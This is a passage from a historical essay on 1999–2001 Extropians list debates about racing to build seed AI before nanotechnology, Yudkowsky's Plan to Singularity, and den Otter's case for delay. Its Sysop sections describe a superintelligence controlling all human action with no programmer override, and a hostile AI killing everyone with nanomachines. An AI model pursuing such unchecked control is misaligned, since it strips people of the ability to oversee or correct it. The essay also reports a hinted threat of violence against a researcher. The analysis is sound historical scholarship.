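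Yudkowsky adopted this diagnosis but not Gubrud's remedy, which was arms control with intrusive inspections and eventually a single international security system. Gubrud admitted that such arrangements would tend to collapse if states kept threatening each other. In the paper, Gubrud also counts advanced AI as a source of the same instability, since a country whose AI fully automated arms production would face the same pressures. Gubrud thought it foolish to expect a small team to build an assembler soon, estimating that it would take billions of dollars and that several countries would probably succeed at about the same time. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's fear of a leak from Zyvex within a few years.

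On 25 January 1999, Yudkowsky argued that nanowar would favour attackers even more than the nuclear standoff did, since nanomachines could themselves use nuclear explosives against a shield. In August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected military goo three months after the first assembler, spaceships after six months, shields against accidental goo after a year, a working lunar colony after two years and uploading after four. He thought shields against military goo would never come. He did not derive the figures, but their order explains his pessimism, because the weapon arrives before any defence or means of escape.

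By November Yudkowsky had dropped accidents from the argument. He told the engineer Spike Jones that he was worried about nanowar, not grey goo, since any half-sane designer could make machines that were not vulnerable to grey goo. He had just read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War began, and had become convinced that people would build nanotechnological weapons and use them, because real wars "are fought with every possible tool". But the main powers of the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them on the battlefields of Europe, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

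This change of emphasis answered Brown's first objection, because Foresight's precautions against accidents, however good, would not restrain an army. It also made the forecast harder to support, because engineering alone cannot show what governments will do in a crisis. Not everyone on the list was willing to set accidents aside. Eugen Leitl called people who did not believe in the danger of grey goo "really scary" and wanted an emergency response team for nanotechnology, like those that deal with attacks on computer networks. Brown (1999) replied on 11 January that his view came from engineering and military science, and asked Leitl to show him the flaw in it.

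### Would slow nanotechnology be safer?

Once Brown understood that Yudkowsky meant war rather than an accident, he agreed that the danger was real and asked how fast the technology would mature. He thought the answer depended on automated engineering, software that can design complex machines without human help. If it existed well before the first assembler, the first military user would have a few weeks' lead, enough to become unbeatable. Brown doubted that scientists would act so decisively, and expected a short arms race and then a war that only a few people on the winning side would survive. If the two technologies arrived together, the early machines would be crude and governments would have time to adjust. He added that the countries likely to develop the technology first wanted neither suicide nor world conquest.

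Two days later Brown bet on this second course, with a side bet on seed AI. Yudkowsky said he would reverse the outcomes. He thought crude nanotechnology would lead to competition and "wars fought with half-baked weapons". A group that mastered the technology at once could seize control of the world with little trouble, and could move people off the Earth if things went wrong. But he thought nanotechnology would, unfortunately, start out crude.

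Brown combined the two views by describing a "danger zone" in which technology moves too fast for institutions to adapt but too slowly for the inventor to solve every problem alone. Slower change leaves society time to cope, and with faster change nobody can threaten the leader. Their disagreement was then about where nanotechnology would fall. In a passage that Brown answered on 8 January, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who studied computational neuroscience, estimated that society takes roughly five to ten years to adapt to something new. By that estimate, the three months between the first assembler and military goo in Yudkowsky's August figures would be far too short.

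Sandberg did not believe there was a safe region at the fast end. On 9 January he wrote that the inventors could take over only if they were very far ahead of everyone else, and he gave several reasons why they would not be. Investors would want a return, so the leading group would have to put much of its effort into products. A second group would soon follow, helped by knowing that it could be done. Somebody who disliked the plan might leak the assembler. He asked whether the directors of 3M, a manufacturer of tape and adhesives, would really vote to conquer the world. He said such scenarios were worth a few novels but were "hardly anything you should base policy on".

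In September, Yudkowsky wrote that once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would be "fully in favor" of its conquering the world immediately to keep the weapons from anyone else. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. Another member replied that people who wanted to take over the world for protection frightened him more than anything else about the future. But Yudkowsky did not expect Zyvex to succeed. In August, he had predicted that the US government would confiscate the technology, and that the result would be a dictatorship or a nanowar.

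In the same August message, Yudkowsky raised an awkward objection to his own case, that a government could also turn an unfinished AI into a weapon. He wrote that he might be as naive about AI as he accused Zyvex of being about assemblers, and that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He guessed in reply that AI would jump sharply from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, the early stages would be too weak to do much harm, the last ones too clever for anyone to control, and the stages between them too short to matter. The case for haste therefore assumed a hard takeoff. In a soft one, racing to build AI would give governments a powerful new weapon in the years when he most feared a war.

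### The Plan and its dates

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a document of about 400 kilobytes that set a target date of 2010 if work started soon. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, subscribers to his restricted list had first heard of it the previous September under the name "Creating the Singularity". The Plan argues that AI is the best way to reach the Singularity and that nanotechnology is the invention most likely to kill everyone, and concludes, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

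To compare when the technologies would arrive, Yudkowsky used what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if work on it continued at the present pace and none of the other technologies on his list arrived first and sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from a 1995 magazine article that quoted Drexler as predicting it for 2015. After allowing for later progress, he gave a 65 percent chance of its arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of recent laboratory results and new investment. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040, and he called all these numbers "best guesses".

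By the CRNS dates, AI was twenty years away in 2000, so building it by 2010 would require doubling the rate of progress, and building it by 2005, Yudkowsky's preferred date, would require quadrupling it. Uploading by 2010 would also require a fourfold acceleration, yet Yudkowsky called this "basically impossible". The difference had to come from how easily money and effort could speed up each field. He argued that a few programmers with computers could advance AI, whereas uploading needed a large laboratory or nanotechnology itself.

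The date for uploading was also the least well supported of the three. In August 1999 Yudkowsky had attributed it to an article by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on analysing the structure of the brain. When den Otter pointed out that the article contained no such estimate, Yudkowsky checked and agreed. Merkle had described how to obtain a detailed wiring diagram of a brain, which would not by itself preserve a person. Yudkowsky still remembered reading 2040 somewhere, and the figure stayed in the Plan.

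Yudkowsky planned to speed up AI enough to beat nanotechnology by starting an industry. Volunteers would build a shared AI architecture in the open, and companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write. The companies would contribute their improvements to the project, which would eventually run a seed AI on rented supercomputers. "The Plan to Singularity" therefore depended on AI being commercially useful long before it became intelligent. It also said the project should be ready to move abroad or go underground if a country banned the work.

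In *The next 100 months*, three months before he published the Plan, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped the Singularity would happen. By 2007, computer owners around the world would regularly donate their spare processing power to a charity on the eighth of each month. The Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist in October 1999, would book the donation for January 2008 and announce, in dull technical language, that it was testing an AI. At nine that morning, the AI would get past its last bottleneck and begin rewriting itself wholesale. An hour later it would take over a small laboratory in the Institute's basement and make an assembler, which by eleven would be copying itself unseen throughout the atmosphere. There would be "No time to panic" before the Singularity followed at two in the afternoon.

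Yudkowsky hoped for this outcome but did not predict it, and the Plan soon dropped the borrowed home computers because a project spread over the whole Internet would be too easy a target for protesters and regulators. In the outcome he wanted from the race, the assembler still appears, and even spreads across the planet, but a superintelligence controls it from the first hour. The result then depends entirely on the superintelligence's goals, which Yudkowsky in those years did not think its builders could decide.

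### The budget and the fallbacks

Yudkowsky asked for small sums. He estimated that about $100,000 would start the project and that $300,000 had to be available to keep it running for three years. The money would pay for two programmers, one to write a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky himself to work on the AI. With $30,000 they could start and hope for grants, and with no money three part-time volunteers could begin very slowly.

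The money would only pay for a start. The Plan admits that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity. Yudkowsky hoped to have a couple of dozen staff after finding a major donor, but even then the project might miss both 2005 and 2010. Meeting the deadline required the industry, and a budget of this size could not guarantee that one would appear.

He therefore also planned for nanotechnology arriving first. The Plan says that 2005 was looking increasingly like the real deadline, and that meeting it would be "damned tenuous". If seed AI came too late, the priority was to save the species rather than particular people, by putting survival stations in space. A station had to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new society, stay out of the line of fire, and exist before anyone had military nanotechnology. Supporters could help get the stations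 built sooner by designing them in advance. By his own August timings, having them ready before military nanotechnology would have been very difficult, since he expected military goo three months before nanotechnology made spaceships practical.

Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was a "brute-force" seed AI. Programmers would design it beforehand and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers, so that speed could make up for its lack of intelligence. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He believed that it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and joked that it was therefore a billionth as smart. (IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second.) He wanted the program designed early to avoid the months of debugging that he had called fatal in January 1999. But programmers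 probably could not have done much of the debugging in advance, since they could not test the design on the hardware it was meant for.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote to someone who hoped to prevent a nanowar, calling the task hopeless in the long run and asking for a delay of at least two years after the first nanocomputers. He said he needed at least 10^17 operations a second to build a seed AI, but probably could not succeed by brute force without 10^21, which he described as a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. He called the difference between the two figures "an order of magnitude", though it is four. If governments licensed the machines, he wanted four or five licences for a group that included himself, EURISKO's author Douglas Lenat and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

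The Plan's remaining fallbacks were more desperate. Surgeons might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to try to make them clever enough to write the AI, although Yudkowsky expected weapons to arrive before medicine that delicate. People might learn to notice their own rationalisations by watching images of their brains, and become trustworthy enough for governments to hand them control of nanotechnology; he gave this only a "fringe probability". If nuclear war came first, it would probably set humanity back by ten to fifty years, after which it would face the same race, so he suggested storing what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia. In January 1999 he had answered Brown that the second attempt might go worse than the first, but he had since partly come round to Brown's view of nuclear war.

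### The value the Plan leaves out

In the Plan's appendix, Yudkowsky explained how to choose between actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value, adding up the results, and taking the action with the highest total. As an illustration, he compared action A1, which leads to nanowar with a probability of 30 percent and to the Singularity with 50 percent, with action A2, for which the probabilities are 20 and 45 percent. He did not say which was better.

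The probabilities don't settle it, because they do not add up to 100 percent. A1 leaves 20 percent for all other futures and A2 leaves 35 percent. Give nanowar a value of 0, the Singularity a value of 1, and everything else a value of v:

- A1 is worth 0.50 + 0.20v
- A2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35v

A2 is the better choice when 0.15v is greater than 0.05, that is, when v is greater than one third. Someone who thinks a world without either event is nearly as good as a Singularity should choose A2, which is safer, while someone who thinks it is almost worthless should choose A1.

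Yudkowsky's other statements suggest a value for v. He thought life as people knew it could end only in self-destruction or the invention of better minds, so a world that had so far avoided both was worth roughly its chance of reaching the Singularity later. In a passage from these years, reproduced in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". With v at 0.3, A1 comes to 0.56 and A2 to 0.555. The hasty action scores half a percentage point higher, but under the Plan's own rule, advice that changes with small errors in the inputs should not decide the matter.

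The calculation also counts every Singularity as a success. If a Singularity has a chance s of turning out well, its value falls to s, and A2, the cautious action, is the better choice once v exceeds s/3. At even odds that threshold is about 0.17, so A2 is clearly better when v is 0.3. The Plan tells readers not to be "picky" about what kind of Singularity they get, which makes sense only if the kinds differ little or if nobody can influence which one comes.

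### When delay pays

The simple model used for the dispute over values also applies to the timing question. The model, which is not Yudkowsky's own, multiplies the chance of surviving until the AI is finished by the chance that it then goes well. Delay can improve the overall odds only if the extra work raises the second chance enough to outweigh any fall in the first.

If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent each year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Suppose an AI finished now has a 0.3 chance of going well, so the chance of survival is also 0.3. If ten more years of work would raise the AI's chance to 0.6, waiting gives a survival chance of 0.60 × 0.6, or about 0.36, which is better than finishing now. If the work would raise it only to 0.5 or less, waiting is worse. In general, an extra year of work improves the chance of survival if it raises the AI's chance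 of going well by more than about 5.3 percent of its current level.

Yudkowsky's dates imply greater danger than this. If his numbers mean a 50 percent chance of nanotechnology by 2010 and a 95 percent chance by 2020, and if nanotechnology always leads to extinction, then waiting from 2010 to 2020 to build AI cuts the chance of surviving until it is built from 50 percent to 5 percent. An AI with a 30 percent chance of going well cannot become ten times as likely to go well, so no amount of extra care could make up for the delay. On these assumptions, haste was right even if the AI's values could be set.

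The argument for haste, however, depends heavily on nanotechnology being almost certainly fatal. If it destroys humanity only half the time, the chance of getting through falls from 0.75 in 2010 to about 0.53 in 2020, and ten years of work would be worthwhile if they raised the AI's chance of going well from 0.3 to anything above 0.43. The Plan is inconsistent on this point. Yudkowsky wrote that the future, left alone, "ends with the world being destroyed" by nanotechnological weapons, but a little later he wrote only of a "significant probability" that they would wipe out humanity, and admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture.

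The model also assumes that one project can choose the date. If a careless rival will finish in 2012 anyway, a careful project gains nothing by waiting until 2020. A race can also change the risks, since people who believe they have five years may skip work they would otherwise do. In 2002, Nick Bostrom published his own argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, which relied less on particular dates and more on the order in which the technologies arrive.

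### The deadline as a forecast

For a while, Yudkowsky's deadline kept moving closer. On 27 November 1999 Spike Jones quoted his response to a press release about making custom molecules: "We're all going to die." In January 2001 Yudkowsky said his expected date for the Singularity had moved up to about 2008, partly because nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. The main reason was that he thought he now knew how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. His range still went up to 2020, but he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

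No one had built a general-purpose assembler by the end of 2026, so there had been no nanowar, which the passage about humanity's 30 percent chance had placed before 2015. That year the Foresight Institute was still offering $250,000 to the first people to build a nanometre-scale robot arm and a simple calculating circuit at the same scale. The arm would be only one component of an assembler. This outcome falls outside the range to which the Plan gave a 95 percent probability. The wider range from January 1999 runs to 2040, but its central date of 2025 has passed.

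Others made the same mistake as Yudkowsky. Drexler had said 2015, and Sandberg thought that the steady shrinking of computer chips pointed to around 2020, though he also thought the change might be a quiet transition. By November 1999, Brown was likewise comparing the coming nanotechnology revolution to the one in computers, with fast improvement but no instant leap. Sandberg and Brown both doubted that nanotechnology would end the world, and their doubts did not depend on its arriving late.

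CRNS dates assume that progress will continue at its current rate, which did not happen with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's curve allowed for assemblers to arrive early or late, but left little room for their development to stall. From 2000 the US government put most of its nanotechnology money into new materials and small devices rather than self-copying machines. In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible, which Drexler denied. *Singularity, part 4*, a later essay from the Foresight Institute, gives an estimate of 2030 or even 2040, on the grounds that nobody would fund the intensive effort that might produce early laboratory prototypes within ten years. Lack of money explains some of the delay, but given the dispute over feasibility, more money might not have been enough.

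AI also missed its date of 2020, but it has come much further than molecular manufacturing, so the order Yudkowsky feared, nanotechnology before AI, has been reversed without anyone carrying out his Plan. Nanomachines still appear in his later writing, in a scenario where a hostile AI invents them and uses them to kill everyone. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* examines this scenario, drawing on advice from the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty about experiments in building with single atoms.

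## Den Otter's case for delay until humans can upload, 1999 to 2000

Yudkowsky's deadline could persuade only people who feared nanotechnology more than superintelligence, and Den Otter feared superintelligence more. He meant to live indefinitely and become a Power himself, and he argued that nobody should create a Power until he could become one. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in two threads on the Extropians list, "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" in March 1999 and "Otter vs. Yudkowsky" a year later, and in a long exchange in the summer of 1999.

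### March 1999: whose Singularity?

On 25 March 1999 den Otter answered the message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance, expecting nanowar before 2015 and seed AI only around 2020. Yudkowsky had said this was why he was not being picky about the kind of Singularity he would accept. Den Otter replied that people had to be picky, and that the only acceptable kind was one in which you personally "transcend", or become a Power. He argued that any other Power, whether an AI or an uploaded person, would be unpredictable to a human, who would be completely at its mercy. He concluded that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself".

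He wanted to leave Earth to survive the wait. He suggested a basic Mars colony that could support itself for at least ten years while research on uploading continued there. He thought distance would protect people from nanotechnological weapons, which he called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but not from a Power.

Michael Lorrey objected that somebody has to upload first, so a rule against anyone else becoming a Power would stop everybody. He proposed screening the candidates with lie detectors and making them swear an oath of office. Den Otter trusted no one, and thought the most dangerous candidates would beat the tests. He planned instead to get rich and form a small group whose members would pool their money and intelligence and all transcend at the same moment. He had no idea what would happen after that. He had also just told Lorrey that the kindest person might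 turn into a genocidal Power, a risk that applied to his future partners too.

Yudkowsky replied the same day that if AI Powers were hostile, Powers that had started as humans almost certainly would be too. In that case only the first person to transcend would survive. He put an average person's chance of being first at one in six billion and said nobody's could exceed one in a hundred. If Powers were friendly, it would not matter who went first, so uploading first would help den Otter only if Powers were hostile and he won the race. Yudkowsky added that AI would arrive sooner than uploading and that delay made a war more likely, so den Otter should want an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of the odds of AI hostility.

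On these figures, AI is the better bet as long as its chance of being friendly exceeds 1 percent. Yudkowsky called that chance "a fifty-fifty coinflip" later that day. But his argument depends on the link between the two kinds of hostility. A programmer can put a mistake into an AI's goals that no human mind contains, and then the AI may be hostile when an uploaded person would not be. Yudkowsky thought the danger of error was greater with people. In another post he said he would trust no mind without seeing its source code, and would trust the AI he was designing over himself.

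Billy Brown wanted to move quickly, but he shared neither man's fears. He argued that if self-improvement was easy, a seed AI would soon reach technologies so exotic that it would not care about humanity's atoms. If it was hard, many minds would improve together and nobody would become invincible. In his view, delay would only let more people die before anyone achieved practical immortality. His argument about the easy case assumes that an AI with no interest in people would not harm them.

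### Summer 1999: how long a delay?

In July den Otter called the plan to build an AI and hope for benevolence "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky answered that he had described slowing the Singularity in almost the same words. He put the first uploads at 2040 and uploading for ordinary people at 2060. He argued that den Otter would therefore have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators and everyone else from uploading for 20.

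Den Otter corrected the figures, saying he had to hold off nanowar for 25 years and AI for 20, because he needed only the first wave of uploads and the Singularity would follow at once. He thought this very hard but feasible. He added that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, ample time to wipe out civilisation if the weapons were as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky's plan did require closing that gap, but he argued that closing a five-year gap by speeding up AI was far easier than closing a 25-year one. Yudkowsky expected that without his own efforts nanowar would come first, then AI, then uploading, and he was working on AI, the first of these he wanted. He said that if uploading had come before AI, he would have been "a big uploading fan".

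Den Otter set a harder requirement for uploading by insisting on continuity. He regarded a scan that destroyed the brain as useless to the person scanned, since only a copy would survive. He preferred a reversible procedure that left the brain intact. It would be tested first on animals and then on eager volunteers, such as gamers, who did not grasp what it could do. Once uploaded, he would try out each upgrade on slow-running copies of himself, then delete the copies or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind, and put this kind of uploading at 2060. He also believed that no human could become a Power intact without a superintelligence's help, which would make the first uploaders "suicide volunteers".

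Den Otter's better argument was that a malevolent AI would kill everyone, whereas other disasters might leave survivors. Like Brown, he thought that most people would survive a nuclear war, and he thought that some might survive even self-copying weapons, on Earth or in space. He was therefore denying the near-certain extinction on which the case for haste depended. Yudkowsky saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal", and added that an AI, unlike a nanomachine, could have a conscience.

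### The Sysop

By January 2000, den Otter was saying that without hard data, people must assume a 50 percent chance of AIs causing human extinction. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!" On 12 March, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* with a proposal meant to satisfy even a selfish opponent.

Yudkowsky proposed a single superintelligence called the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. He still believed that nobody could coerce an advanced mind, so he expected its instructions to work by what he called momentum. The Sysop would follow them "for lack of anything better to do", unless it discovered that some other goal was objectively right. It would offer everyone the chance to upload and upgrade, and would stop them from harming each other. To do that, it would have to remain more intelligent than den Otter's upgraded mind and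 have either overwhelming defences or, more likely, control of all his dealings with the physical world. Den Otter would act by sending requests to the Sysop, which would grant any that hurt nobody. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive.

Den Otter asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He argued that a glitch or a change of goals could turn it into anything, and that nobody under its control would be strong enough to stop it. He compared the scheme to a government putting chips in people's heads to correct their behaviour, which the libertarians on the list would never accept. Yudkowsky answered that such schemes fail because humans evolved to be corruptible, and an AI has no such history. He added that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter objected that a few hours might be millions of years of thinking for the Sysop, and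 that a longer life always brings more opportunities for failure. The total risk can still be small if the risk per hour falls quickly enough. If it is 1 percent in the first hour and halves every hour after that, the total never reaches 2 percent. Neither man had evidence about whether a Sysop's risk would fall like this.

Yudkowsky had considered a "programmer override", which would let the builders overrule the Sysop. He rejected it because he thought planning for one would create social anxiety, which would do more damage than having no override. The builders would "just have to get it right the first time", by which he meant producing a design that could tolerate flaws. His reason concerned publicity rather than engineering, and he did not explain how he had weighed the two dangers. Bostrom had proposed a democratic override in 1998.

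Den Otter would accept a temporary Sysop that raised everyone to about the same level and then shut itself down, but only once uploading and escape into space had clearly failed. Until then, Yudkowsky could continue his research as long as he held back "the final steps". Yudkowsky thought waiting was itself dangerous, because builders might have to start an untested Sysop with missiles already on the way, or might find that governments had banned self-improving programs.

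On 18 March den Otter suggested building between three and ten independent Sysops and carrying out only commands that a majority approved. Airliners and the Space Shuttle used several computers in this way. But voting helps only if each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each of three Sysops independently has a 70 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least two are sound is 78 percent. At the 30 percent that Yudkowsky gave a single Sysop, it is 22 percent. Unsound Sysops with different aims might still block one another, which would give some protection, but Sysops built to one design would probably share its flaws. Den Otter also joked that the Sysops might begin by trying to assassinate each other, and the vote would bind only those that complied with it.

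### 30 percent against 0.1 percent

On 14 March Yudkowsky wrote that a Sysop had at least a 30 percent chance of working. Without one, he argued, uploading had no more than a 0.1 percent chance of working for any given person, even if the technology existed. He asked readers to imagine choosing between two boxes with those chances of survival, and said everything else was irrelevant.

When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky admitted, "30% I pulled out of thin air." He had derived the other figure by supposing that a thousand people upload together. They cannot stay exactly level as they upgrade themselves, so one pulls ahead and eliminates the rest. If everyone is equally likely to be that one, each person's chance of surviving is one in a thousand.

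Den Otter replied that the 30 percent was invented and that the real chance could be anything, including less than 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, the Sysop would still have ten times the chance that uploading had, but at 0.05 percent it would have only half. But Den Otter had little reason to assume a chance that low, because he had agreed that an AI's motives were as likely to be good as bad. For the Sysop's chance to be 0.05 percent, an AI with good motives would have to fail 999 times in 1,000.

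The derived figure is easier to attack, since it depends on the assumption that uploaders never share power. Let c be the chance that a thousand uploaders reach a lasting settlement under which all of them survive. If they fail, only one survives. Each uploader's chance of survival is then c + (1 − c)/1000.

| Chance that a Sysop works | Chance that uploaders share power (c) | Each uploader's chance | Better bet for an uploader |
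|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.1% | Sysop, 300 times better |
| 1% | 0% | 0.1% | Sysop, 10 times better |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0.1% | Uploading, twice as good |
| 30% | 10% | about 10% | Sysop, 3 times better |
| 30% | 40% | about 40% | Uploading |

Both men made arguments about c that weakened their own cases. In July 1999 den Otter thought that uploaders would more likely compromise than fight. But he argued in an August reply to Max More that a superintelligence gains nothing from having equals, risks harm from them, and will therefore try to limit their number. That was his reason for distrusting AIs, and it applies equally to a thousand uploaded partners. Yudkowsky argued that the uploaders would want a peace treaty, because owning the whole solar system is not a thousand times as much fun as owning a thousandth of it. He expected them to build a Sysop to enforce the treaty. If he was right,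 den Otter was choosing between a Sysop that humans built soon and one that uploaded, cleverer people built later, and the 0.1 percent did not describe either.

The odds also depend on the size of the group. If only three people upload and one wins, each has a 33 percent chance, which is better than the odds with the Sysop even if they never share power. But a group of three would have less money and talent for inventing uploading, and almost no one could expect to be in it. In the summer Yudkowsky had put den Otter's chance of being among the first six uploaders at one in a billion, or 1 percent on "extremely optimistic" assumptions. He compared this with a pessimistic 10 percent chance that AIs would be benevolent. Paul Hughes accepted the uploading figures but asked why AIs should be benevolent at all. By March 2000, Yudkowsky's estimate of AI's advantage over uploading had grown from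 tenfold to three-hundredfold without any new evidence.

The uploading figures in the table leave out the chance of reaching the point where uploading was possible. If the world had only a one in five chance of avoiding both nanowar and AI until 2040, even uploaders who were certain to share power would have only a 20 percent chance as of 2000. The AI also had to arrive before nanotechnology, and in August 1999 Yudkowsky had said that his chance of managing this was "dropping into the 30s". Multiplied by a 50 percent chance that the AI's motives would be favorable, that gives between 15 and 20 percent. Den Otter's own estimate, which Yudkowsky quoted, was better than 10 percent for everybody and up to 50 percent for those who took part in the upload. Den Otter did not derive his figures either. The two boxes could not settle the main disagreement, which was about whether anyone could hold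 off AI and war for decades and whether uploaders would keep the peace.

### Self-interest and everyone else

Den Otter separated the practical dispute from the philosophical question of whether personal survival matters more than creating superintelligent successors. Yudkowsky replied that he was not asking Den Otter to give up his selfishness. He claimed that the same action was correct under selfishness, altruism and "Externalism", apparently his name for serving whatever goals turn out to be objectively right.

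If the Sysop has a 30 percent chance of success and an uploader has a 0.1 percent chance of winning the contest, a selfish uploader and an altruist should both prefer the Sysop. If the Sysop's chance is only 0.05 percent, the selfish uploader should prefer the contest. An altruist would still build the Sysop, because a 0.05 percent chance of saving six billion people saves three million on average, while the contest leaves one survivor. An altruist might also reject both and look for a safer way to wait.

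They also valued time differently. When den Otter said that an extra decade of life was worth having, Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had already lived five trillion person-years, so ten more years for six billion people would add only about 1 percent. Then he remembered that den Otter was "only doing the calculations for den Otter", for whom ten years would be a large part of a lifetime. Yudkowsky also cited the 150,000 people who died every day as a reason not to delay, but those deaths mattered to den Otter only if he might be one of them.

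They also disagreed about what counted as survival. Den Otter required an unbroken stream of consciousness from his present self to the Power, and he wanted to be master of his own domain. Yudkowsky called it a "stupid prejudice" to care which mind a Power had grown from if the results were identical. At the original odds, a preference for independence alone could not justify den Otter's choice, since he would have to value life under a Sysop at less than one three-hundredth of life as his own master. If uploaders had a 10 percent chance of sharing power, he would only have to value life under a Sysop at less than about a third of life as his own master.

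In August 1999 Yudkowsky told den Otter that it was "not my job to care whether or not humanity survives", though he thought AI gave humanity the best chance of surviving. Den Otter was no more concerned about other people, and wrote that the destruction of the Earth, or even the universe, "makes no difference to the dead".

### "Both!"

Den Otter also needed a way to impose the delay. Dan Fabulich, who had questioned in 1998 whether a superintelligence would care about morality, thought den Otter and Yudkowsky could pursue most of their plans together. In a reply headed "Both!", he suggested getting into space and building the seed AI, each as fast as possible. Different specialists would do each job, and programmers could even work on the seed from orbit by radio. Yudkowsky said he was "totally on board with both", but worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. He thought a ban could not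 prevent AI forever but might delay it until nanotechnology had killed most people or everyone.

Fabulich asked what such a law would forbid. Yudkowsky's plan started with a better programming language and a good debugger, a tool for finding mistakes in programs. Fabulich asked whether the law would ban all debuggers or only "smart" ones, and whether it would ban compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, if they could improve themselves. With big enough computers, somebody could run a brute-force search for an AI, so a strict ban would have to cover ordinary programming tools and eventually powerful computers. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but den Otter needed a delay of only about twenty years, and a law might slow large projects without catching every compiler. Fabulich conceded that den Otter might upload first if he set up enough roadblocks.

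Den Otter denied that he wanted a law. He said he had written "curbed" without saying that the state should do it. When Fabulich pressed him, he said private individuals could warn the leading AI scientists and their funders that the research might wipe out humanity. He thought most of them were naive rather than evil and would listen. They might agree to a compromise such as mass uploading with the help of a weak AI. If they refused, "one would have to resort to more, um, *coercive* means".

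Den Otter had hinted at this before, in July 1999, when he remarked, with a winking face, that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI would not be very hard. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but said it would gain only a few years, because "you can't steer a car by selectively shooting out the tires". He added that it would also remove someone who worked on enhancing human intelligence, which den Otter wanted. Den Otter answered that shooting out the tyres does at least slow the car down.

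## The Singularity Institute and the dispute over open development, 2000 to 2001

In July 2000, four months after describing the Sysop to den Otter, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, then called Sabine Stoeckel. The Institute backed the call for haste and gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

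Sources disagree about which day in July 2000 the Singularity Institute was founded. Timelines Wiki gives 27 July. A Wikipedia article that a blogger copied under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005) gives 22 July and does not list Sabine Atkins as a founder. It refers readers to the incorporation papers but quotes no date from them. The date of incorporation is more likely to be 27 July, a Thursday, because 22 July was a Saturday, when government offices are normally closed. The founders may have signed the papers on 22 July.

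Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the Institute's first money. It began taking public donations in April 2001, once it had charitable status. Yudkowsky announced this in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* and told donors that their gifts were tax-deductible. He was then the Singularity Institute's only full-time worker.

Haste also served as a fundraising argument. In October 2000 a member of the Extropians list reasoned that if the Extropy Institute brought the Singularity forward by four days, every ten dollars given to it would save six lives, far more than the Red Cross could. At 150,000 deaths a day, four days comes to 600,000 lives, so the estimate implies total donations of about $1 million. It also assumes that the Singularity would save everyone. Samantha Atkins replied that she hoped the writer was joking, that the Singularity might destroy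 billions of lives instead, and that the work had to be broader than "simply racing toward Singularity".

As of 17 October 2000, the Institute's introductory web page predicted that its AI would become transhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky's Plan had already forecast AI for 2020 at the current rate of progress. The Institute also stated that an AI of its design would be friendly to humanity, and that the Institute would not exist if it believed otherwise, though in March Yudkowsky had given a Sysop only a 30 percent chance of working.

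### From an industry to a private team

In January 2000 Yudkowsky had thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. His plan to share the work with volunteers and companies relied on open source, in which anyone may read a program's code, change it and send in improvements. He argued that every brilliant idea uses up resources in a closed project but attracts more programmers to an open one. He called the shared design Aicore and compared it to the basic protocols of the World Wide Web, which small teams developed before the rest of the world filled the Web with content.

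Yudkowsky wanted the AI industry to begin with a modest tool that would help programmers find mistakes, rather than with artificial experts, which earlier AI companies had promised and failed to deliver. Programmers needed the help because people have no natural sense for code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies had a strong reason to adopt such a tool.

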